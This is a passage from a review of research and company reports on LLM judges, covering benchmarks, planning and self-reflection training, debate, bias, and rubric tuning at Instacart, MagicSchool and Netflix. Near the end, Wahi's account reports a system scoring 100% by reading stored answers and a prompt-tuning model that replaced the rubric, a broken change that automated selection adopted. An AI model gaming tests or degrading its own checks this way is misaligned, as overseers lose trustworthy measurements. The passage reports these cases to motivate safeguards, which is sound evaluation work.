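*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 judges on 5,352 pairs of answers to tasks in writing code, repairing code and writing unit tests. Only one answer in each pair is correct, so guessing gives 50%. Qwen3-8B, a general reasoning model, averaged 65.6% over the three tasks. Two 70-billion-parameter models trained specifically for judging, Self-Taught and Skywork-Critic, averaged 56.4% and 56.0%. Qwen3-8B's lead came from writing and repairing code. On unit tests it scored 54.1%, not far above chance.

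Jiang, Chen and colleagues attribute the reasoning models' advantage largely to self-verification, but they don't isolate its effect because no condition removes the self-checks from an otherwise unchanged model. The 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter judges differ in underlying model, training data and age as well as in how they reason.

Four of the 26 judges allow a closer comparison, because three of them started from the fourth:

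| Model | Further training | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | None | 64.7% |
| RM-R1-14B | Judging answers against rubrics it writes itself | 63.1% |
| DeepCoder-14B | Writing code | 66.0% |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | Solving maths problems, then coding problems | 73.9% |

All four are reasoning models, so self-checking alone can't explain a spread of nearly 11 points. The model that improved most was trained to solve problems, while the one trained to judge with rubrics got slightly worse. The 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 did 5.1 points worse than its starting model. Jiang, Chen and colleagues suspect that the data for training judges contain too little code. If so, the result is weak evidence about rubrics in general, but it still shows that a trained form of decomposition can fail to help a model that already reasons.

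Reasoning didn't remove position bias either. Swapping the order of the two answers changed some judges' accuracy by as much as 14 points. On all three tasks, RM-R1-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better when the correct answer came second. Wang, Lou and colleagues had found the same bias in DeepSeek-R1.

### Judges trained to plan and to review

A few research groups have trained judges in ways that come closer to separating planning from checking. *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (Saha, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced EvalPlanner, which writes an evaluation plan from the instruction alone, then sees the two answers, carries out the plan and gives a verdict. To produce training data, a model wrote five plans for each instruction and carried out each plan eight times, four times with the answers in each order. The only training signal was whether the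 verdict was right. The model first learned to imitate outputs that reached the right verdict, then learned through direct preference optimisation (DPO) to favour them over outputs that reached the wrong one.

Saha, Li and colleagues intend DPO to improve both the plans and their execution. In the pairs as they define them, however, the successful and the failed output contain the same plan. DPO works on the difference between the two outputs' log-probabilities, and each of these splits into two parts:

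log p(plan and execution) = log p(plan) + log p(execution | plan)

Both outputs contain the same plan, so the plan's contribution cancels in the DPO loss. DPO therefore directly trains the model to execute plans better, and improves its planning at most as a side effect.

On RewardBench, the model scored 84.0% before training and 86.2% after being trained to output verdicts without reasoning. Training it to imitate successful plans and executions instead gave 86.8%, and adding DPO raised that to 90.5%. More than half the total gain came from the DPO stage, which mainly improves execution. This is modest evidence for depth over breadth, but "execution" covers all the reasoning about the two answers, not only the self-checks, and no version removes the self-checks alone.

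The form of the plan also affected accuracy, which was 83.9% with a list of criteria, 84.8% with verification questions, and 86.8% when the model could plan in any form. The usual forms of decomposition may therefore be worse than a plan the model devises for each case.

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train judges without requiring a plan. In the basic version, the judge earned a reward of 1 for a correct verdict. In another, it earned the reward only if its verdicts were correct with the responses shown in both orders. The judges learned to set out criteria, write a reference answer and re-evaluate the responses, although the reward did not require these steps.

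They also trained an 8-billion-parameter judge with two different prompts, one that just asked it to think and one that told it to plan and then carry out the plan. Each prompt did better on three of six benchmarks, and the averages were 61.5% and 61.7%. An instruction to plan therefore seems redundant for a model trained this way. The learned steps may not have been enough, though, since even the 70-billion-parameter judge changed its verdict on about a fifth of JudgeBench pairs when the order of the answers was swapped.

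*CAMEL* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a judge to review its own verdicts. The prompt lists five criteria, including accuracy and relevance, and asks for an immediate verdict, a reconsideration based on the criteria, and a final verdict. During training, the researchers used each pair of responses twice, forcing the immediate verdict to be "A" once and "B" once, and rewarded only the final verdict. A judge that always repeated the forced verdict would be right half the time, so it had to learn to overturn some. The review raised the accuracy of the trained 14-billion-parameter judge by 2.3 points on RewardBench, 9.4 on RM-Bench and 6.4 on JudgeBench.

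This prompt is close to the full combination of sub-questions and self-reflection, but the immediate verdict is a single token, so the model can reason only in the review. Ordinary chain-of-thought could therefore explain the gain. The training makes this more likely because its forced verdicts are wrong exactly half the time and so contain no information. The model's best strategy is to ignore them and judge afresh rather than criticise them.

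Zhu and colleagues also tried skipping the review when the model gave one verdict at least 148 times the probability of the other. This kept 61% to 83% of the gain on the three benchmarks.

Qin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ReflectRM*, separate the effect of training from the effect of reflecting during a judgment. They trained Qwen3 models to pick the better of two answers, and also to pick the better of two of their own analyses, where "better" meant the one that had led to a right verdict. During a judgment, the model writes eight analyses and takes the one it generated with the most confidence as a benchmark. It compares the other seven with that one, then takes a majority vote among those it prefers. These are average accuracies over four test sets:

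| Stage | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 72.7% | 75.1% |
| Trained to compare answers | 73.5% | 76.1% |
| Also trained to compare analyses | 75.2% | 76.6% |
| Also compares analyses during the judgment | 76.4% | 77.3% |

Learning to compare analyses improved the verdicts by 1.7 and 0.5 points, even when the model didn't compare any during the judgment. Comparing them during the judgment added another 1.2 and 0.7 points but requires 15 outputs instead of one. The reported results don't include a plain majority vote among the eight analyses. Whitehouse and colleagues gained up to 1.5 points by voting among 32 outputs, so voting might account for all of this second gain.

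### Longer reasoning and cognitive bias

If longer reasoning works like careful thought in people, it should weaken the biases that psychologists associate with quick judgments. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested this with seven models, four limits on thinking (0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens) and 12,350 calls. The 30 test items were short management decisions that covered six biases, such as anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number. Each item had a plain version and a version with a biasing cue, and the model chose from a scale of 7 or 11 options. The bias score is:

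s = k × (mean choice with the cue − mean choice without it) / (number of options − 1)

The factor k is 1 or −1, set so that a positive score means a shift in the direction that psychologists expect in people.

No model's bias reliably shrank as it reasoned more. Reasoning models had slightly larger shifts than their non-reasoning counterparts, by 0.031 on average, but the difference could be due to chance. Anchoring averaged 0.163, or about 1.6 steps on an 11-option scale, and persisted even when models reasoned longest. Four of the other five biases went in the opposite direction from humans' in every model, though only the reversal for framing (whether the prompt describes a choice as a gain or a loss) was statistically reliable.

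The token limits didn't control the amount of reasoning well. Claude Haiku 4.5 used an average of 437 tokens at the lowest limit above zero and 620 at the highest. GPT-5.1 used about 117 at each, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the 1,024-token limit. The test of whether bias falls with more reasoning therefore depends mainly on Claude's results, which cover a fairly narrow range. Kraishan also had the models restate every number in the prompt before answering. This lowered anchoring on all five relevant items, but only by 0.015 on average, and the result fell just short of statistical significance.

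This seems to conflict with Jayarao and colleagues' results for a 4-billion-parameter judge. Turning thinking on raised the judge's consistency from 86.6% to 91.8% when they added a claim that 90% of people preferred one answer, and from 73.9% to 83.5% when they padded the worse answer. The tasks may explain the difference, because each RewardBench pair has a better answer, while the management decisions have no right answer. A judge that works out which answer is better has a reason to disregard the cue.

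### Measuring how deep a self-check goes

Reasoning models often reach an answer and then try another solution before they finish. In *FoE* ("Forest of Errors"), Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested whether the later solutions help on competition maths and hard science questions. They excluded cases in which every solution was correct. In the remaining cases, later solutions turned a right answer into a wrong one 13% to 21% of the time, depending on the model and test, and turned a wrong answer into a right one 1% to 7% of the time. When the first solution was wrong, later solutions corrected it 1% to 8% of the time.

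The published figures also allow a rough estimate of how often a later solution turns a right answer wrong. Qwen3-8B's final accuracy on the maths test was 61.1%. If it always tried a later solution and based its final answer on that, about 65% of its first solutions were right. Later solutions would have made about 10% of those wrong and corrected about 6% of the wrong ones, which would have lowered its accuracy by around 4 points.

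To explain this, Jiang, Dong and colleagues traced how one error leads to others. They call an initial mistake and the errors that follow from it a tree. On the maths test, Qwen3-8B's first solutions contained an average of 6.9 trees and its later ones 8.1, with more errors in each tree. When a later error was fixed but its source was not, the source soon led to a new error in 84% of cases. An evaluator that had classed headphones as clothing could fail in the same way if a review corrected only the refund period.

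They also measured the self-checks themselves. A language model first marks each passage in which the reasoning model explicitly doubts or verifies its work. The number of these passages is the frequency of reflection, and each passage also gets two scores:

completeness = corrective actions covered / actions on a checklist

depth = steps completed in order / steps in the shortest correct repair

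The reasoning model generates several continuations from just before the passage, and a judge picks the most thorough one and turns it into the checklist for measuring completeness. A stronger model writes the repair used to measure depth. In the refund case, the repair might have three steps: noticing that the 30-day line covers only some goods, recognising headphones as electronics, and changing the period to 14 days. A self-check that completed only the first step would have a depth of one third.

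These scores resemble breadth and depth, though they describe a single self-check rather than a whole evaluation. Between Qwen3-8B's first and last solutions, the frequency of reflection fell by 62.5%, completeness by 68.2% and depth by 82.1%. When the researchers inserted a note that there was an error, the model properly corrected it in 67.1% of cases during the first solution but in only about 5% during later ones, where it more often changed the wording but kept the faulty logic, or made no correction.

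Part of the decline may occur because the problems with later solutions are probably harder. The scores for a fourth solution, for example, include only problems on which the model wrote at least four. The scores also depend on language models to find the self-checks and write the repairs. The results don't apply directly to a second pass, which reviews a verdict instead of attempting the problem again, but they do undermine the assumption that a longer chain of thought contains deeper checks.

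Training a model to reflect more can also make it too cautious. In *REIN* (2026), researchers trained a model on grade-school maths with one, two or three nested rounds of reflection and correction, and let it decline to answer. Going from one round to three lowered the hallucination rate from 0.11 to 0.06. But the model answered fewer questions, and its effective accuracy fell from 85.0% to 77.9%.

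### Breadth, depth or training

When accuracy is higher with thinking on, the final verdicts alone don't show which part of the process improved. In the simple model of breadth (b) and depth (d), the share of flaws caught is b × d. Suppose thinking raises that share from 42% to 57%. Breadth could have risen from 0.60 to 0.81 while depth stayed at 0.70, or depth could have risen from 0.70 to 0.95 while breadth stayed at 0.60.

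Training is another possible explanation for better judgements. AceReason-Nemotron judged code better after practice at solving problems, and Qin and colleagues' models gave better single verdicts after practice at comparing analyses. In both cases, training may simply have made the models better at recognising right answers. Switching thinking on and off in one model keeps its weights the same but changes the breadth, the depth and the amount of text all at once.

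Researchers could estimate b and d by using planted errors, like those in Habicht and colleagues' restaurant requests. They would estimate b by counting how often the reasoning mentions the planted error, and d by counting how often the evaluator judges the error correctly when the reasoning does mention it. These estimates would be imperfect, because a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced it. Kraishan cites earlier work in which reasoning models were swayed by hints but mentioned them less than half the time.

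A more direct test would interrupt the reasoning when the model first reaches a verdict, record that verdict, and then let the model continue. Comparing the first and final verdicts would give the correction and damage rates, which are not normally visible in reasoning models. Running the test with and without a rubric would also show whether sub-questions still help a model that already checks its own work.

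## Reports from evaluators in use

Companies that run LLM evaluators mainly want a working system, so they have little reason to measure what each part contributes. Their reports are still useful because they cover real customers, company-specific rules, and problems that rarely appear in test sets. In 2025, the grocery-delivery company Instacart described LACE (LLM-Assisted Chatbot Evaluation), the system it uses to check its customer-support chatbot. LACE combines decomposition with self-reflection.

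### Instacart's three methods

LACE evaluates a whole conversation against true-or-false criteria under five dimensions: query understanding, answer correctness, chat efficiency, client satisfaction and compliance. Answer correctness, for example, covers contextual relevancy, factual correctness, consistency and usefulness. The results add up to a total score. Instacart found that true-or-false verdicts were more consistent and closer to human judgment than ratings on a scale from 1 to 10.

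The company tried three ways of applying the criteria:

1. In direct prompting, the model judges the conversation in a single pass.
2. In reflection, it then looks for biases or gaps in its first evaluation and revises it.
3. In debate, one model call plays a highly critical customer and another defends the chatbot, neither seeing the other's assessment. A third call reads the conversation and both assessments and gives the verdict.

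Instacart's second method combines sub-questions with self-reflection, but the company gives accuracy figures only for debate. Debate was nearly perfect on simple criteria such as professionalism, and over 90% accurate on criteria that depend on knowledge of the business. Without figures for reflection and direct prompting, nobody can tell whether reflection helped. The second pass that Biskupski and Kleber tested also sounded sensible but lowered nearly every score, so a plausible description isn't enough to show that the method works.

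Even the figure for debate is hard to interpret, because Instacart doesn't say how many conversations it covers or how many of those failed, and high accuracy means little if failures are rare.

Some of the accuracy probably comes from facts in the prompt. In one example, a customer reports that the shopper's card was declined and then describes their own digital wallet. Instacart's shoppers pay with company cards, so a reply about the customer's wallet doesn't address the problem. An evaluator that lacks this fact can't get it through self-reflection. Instacart added such facts to the prompt and attributes most of the remaining errors to ambiguous cases or missing knowledge. It also got its best results with o1-preview, an early reasoning model that would do some checking of its own under any of the three methods.

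### Debate as an alternative to self-reflection

A model that reviews its own verdict may defend it, whereas the judge in Instacart's debate has no earlier verdict and reads a case for each side before deciding. For the refund reply, the critical customer might question the 30-day period, but might only complain about the tone.

*CourtEval* (Kumar, Nargund and Sridhar, 2025) tested a similar design. A grader scores a text, a critic attacks the score, a defender answers the critic, and the grader scores the text again. With GPT-4o on SummEval, the average Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.621, compared with 0.592 for an earlier method with a critic but no defender and 0.517 for G-Eval, which asks for a score without an explanation. The main comparison doesn't include a majority vote that uses the same amount of computation, so the gain over G-Eval could come from extra reasoning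 or extra calls. The figures also need replication because, with Gemini on Topical-Chat, all eight correlations are exactly 0.010 higher with the defender than without it, which is unusual for separately calculated results.

Song, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, found that debate made scores worse. Six models scored 600 Korean essays and 700 summaries from 1 to 5. In the debate, a strict judge and a lenient judge read each other's scores and reasons over four rounds, and the final score was the average of their two scores. The error in the table is the root-mean-square difference from human scores, so lower is better:

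| Procedure | Error on essays | Error on summaries | Mean essay score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 0.644 | 0.682 | 3.35 |
| Strict judge alone | 0.973 | 0.884 | 2.73 |
| Debate between two neutral judges | 0.733 | 0.687 | 3.25 |
| Debate between strict and lenient judges | 0.935 | 0.813 | 2.90 |

The mean human score for the essays was 3.49. The strict judge caused most of the error, and the lenient judge didn't offset it. The final scores were closer to what the strict judge gave when working alone than to what the lenient judge gave.

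Instacart's critical customer is also a strict role, but its assessment goes to a separate judge instead of into an average. Keeping the two sides apart may also help, since *Judging with Many Minds* (2025) found that bias rose sharply after the first round of debate and that further rounds didn't undo it. Neither study tested Instacart's arrangement, so its effect on accuracy is uncertain.

### When one fault fails several criteria

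Instacart observed that models struggle to separate closely related criteria, so a single fault can cause failures on several of them. In one published conversation, a customer wrote "Continue where we left off" and the chatbot repeated its previous message. LACE recorded two failures for this repetition, one for losing the context and one for inefficiency.

Both verdicts can be right if the criteria overlap, since the repeated message did lose the context and waste time. But a fault can also affect how the judge rates unrelated qualities. For example, a polite reply with the wrong refund period might fail on politeness too. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) found that models tend to give similar scores on different dimensions even when some are clearly weaker. Psychologists call the same tendency in human raters the halo effect.

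To limit such effects, *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for rubric-based evaluation, makes a separate call for each criterion, as does *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) in its main tests. But separate calls don't help when the criteria overlap.

Instacart lets its evaluation criteria overlap. It tries to identify the main problem and has the model give a reason for each verdict, which can show that two failures have the same cause. This may be enough to fix the chatbot, but a repeated message that fails two criteria still counts twice in the total score.

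### Repeating a verdict to remove false alarms

Long checklists also produce false alarms, as the calculation with ten questions showed. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools. Over six months, 2.5 million evaluations produced 140,000 failures, and a second model did not confirm 94% of them.

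For most of its 21 evaluators, MagicSchool ran the same judge from scratch up to five times and flagged a response only if every run failed it. The judge wasn't asked to criticise its own verdicts. MagicSchool chose a judge model for each evaluator and rewrote many of the rubrics so that a response couldn't fail on a single checklist item. The flattery rubric, for example, had failed responses with three phrases of praise close together, even when they gave a student useful corrections.

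On 2,482 synthetic test cases, the number of flags fell from 4,002 to 88, and the share of flags that were correct rose from 0.6% to 49%. The team had chosen its settings using these same cases, so the evaluators may do worse on new ones.

Requiring every run to agree can also hide real problems. If a judge catches a flaw in 80% of runs, five independent runs all catch it only 33% of the time. The new evaluators caught all 570 deliberately severe failures in a separate test, but that test didn't measure how many subtler failures they miss. On the 2,482 cases, the number of correct flags rose from 24 to 43. Requiring agreement can only remove flags, so the increase must come from the new rubrics, the new judge models or random variation. Rohlfs and colleagues didn't test each change separately.

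### Netflix revises the rubric, not the verdict

Netflix uses reflection to improve the instructions for future verdicts. Its evaluator checks short explanations of why the service recommends a title, such as a comparison with something the viewer has watched. Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, describe the method, which the Netflix Technology Blog also covered on 14 October 2026. There is a separate judge for each of three criteria, and the tuning works as follows:

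1. The judge gives a verdict and a reason for each explanation in a set that people have already labelled. The people also gave a reason whenever they failed one.
2. The system collects the wrong verdicts. Another model call also finds cases where the judge and the person both failed the explanation but for different reasons.
3. A model called the reflector reads these mistakes and rewrites the rubric.
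4. The process repeats, and the system keeps the rubric that does best on a separate set of labelled examples.

Suppose the shop's evaluator accepted the refund reply, and a person marked it unacceptable because headphones have a 14-day refund period. The reflector could add an instruction to identify the type of product before checking the period. That would also help with later replies about laptops and cameras, without an extra call for each verdict. If the person had given only the label, without the reason, the reflector might have attributed the error to the reply's tone.

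A model that reviews its own verdict has to work out whether the verdict is wrong. In Netflix's method, the labels identify the mistakes and the reasons humans gave explain them, so the reflector has information that the judge lacked. Netflix can also measure whether a new rubric does more good than harm before using it. The final test uses examples that played no part in the tuning, so the labels don't give away the answers as they did in studies that let a model revise only its wrong answers.

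Kong and colleagues compared this method with one in which the reflector saw only wrong labels. On one criterion, reflection on labels alone made the judge worse in every round, so the system kept the original rubric. Adding human reasons improved the judge on that criterion. On another, the reasons helped the judge catch more bad explanations, but it also rejected more good ones. On the third, the original rubric was already close to the best possible. *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026), FORSMILE's Japanese account of the blog post, reports a difference between the two methods on only one criterion, so the evidence for the other gain is weaker.

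During Netflix's tests, at least three people also label each of about 300 explanations every week. The majority label counts as correct, and the system raises an alert if the judge's score falls more than two standard deviations below the raters' average. This limit drops in weeks when the explanations are harder, but one careless rater can also lower it. If three raters score 0.95, 0.93 and 0.70, the average is 0.86 and the limit is about 0.58, so a judge that scored 0.60 would raise no alert. Netflix's judge stayed within the limit throughout a five-week test, so the company hasn't yet had to retune it in response to an alert.

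In that test, viewers who saw explanations watched 0.2% more titles that were new to them. The comparison group saw no explanations, so the result doesn't show what the judge contributed.

A model can also help produce human labels. sysdesign-wiki's *Evaluating Netflix Show Synopses with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes about 600 labelled examples for another Netflix evaluator, which judges show synopses. Several writers scored each synopsis, a language model combined their scores into a final label, and the writers reviewed only the cases with substantial disagreement.

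### Instructions against bias and the order of the output

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports an attempt to make a judge less generous by rewriting its instructions. The judge scored 54 code repositories from 1 to 5. It gave a 4 to a repository that contained production passwords and silently discarded every error, and it described the error handling as defensive. The judge had examined the relevant code, so telling it to look more carefully might not have helped.

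The table gives the number of scores that exactly matched the reference and the average error in points:

| Round | Change | Exact matches | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Tighter definitions of the scores | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for subscriptions left open | 23 | 0.72 |
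| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 | 0.57 |

Four rounds of new instructions produced no lasting gain. The last change kept the rubric and reversed the order of the output, so that the model gave its reasons before its score. The earlier order may also explain why step-by-step verification had helped so little, since any checking the model wrote in its reasons came after the score.

The improvement is small, with five more exact matches than the previous round and three more than the original. Wahi ran each version once. People had scored only 15 of the repositories, and a model calibrated to their scores labelled the other 39. The result also conflicts with *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), in which giving the verdict before the critique was the most accurate order in five of eight settings. Evaluators that gave the verdict first reached more positive verdicts than those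 that gave the critique first, so they got more of the positive cases right but fewer of the negative ones. Developers should therefore test both orders.

Instacart has the model write its evaluation as free text, then uses a second model or a simple program to convert it to JSON. Requiring JSON from the start limits which words the model can choose and may make its judgment worse. The separate step also let Instacart use o1-preview, which reasoned well but didn't format JSON reliably.

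The conversion can itself introduce errors. In one of Wahi's early systems, a model meant to improve the judge's prompt replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned text with no scores, and the software filled in a 3 for everything. This lowered the average error from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system selected the broken prompt. Treating missing scores as failures would have exposed the problem.

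Wahi recommends treating the judge's opinion as advice and having fixed checks decide whether to adopt a change:

- Run tests where the model can't read stored answers. One system scored 100% by reading them and 68% without access.
- Use one component to propose changes and another to apply them.
- Reject any change that breaks the output format, even if a model has approved it.
- Keep some test cases out of the tuning. One judge matched 80% of the human scores on the 15 repositories used to tune it, but only 52% of the scores on all 54.
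- Include a case that no honest evaluation can pass, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

The drop from 80% to 52% is also a reason to be cautious about Instacart's accuracy figure of over 90%. Instacart repeatedly compared LACE with human ratings and rewrote the criteria where they disagreed, but it doesn't say whether it measured accuracy on conversations kept out of that process.

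Wahi's systems blocked or reversed 13 changes over about 50 rounds. A reviewing model had approved six of these, but measurements then showed a drop in the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%.

Measurement depends on correct labels, however. In another of Wahi's cases, a data-loading error marked a contract with missing tax clauses as compliant. The system treated the correct objection to the contract as a mistake and deleted the tax rules from the prompt. Test cases with the same error wouldn't have revealed the problem, but a person reading the new prompt might have noticed that the rules were gone. Netflix requires such a review before it uses a new rubric.
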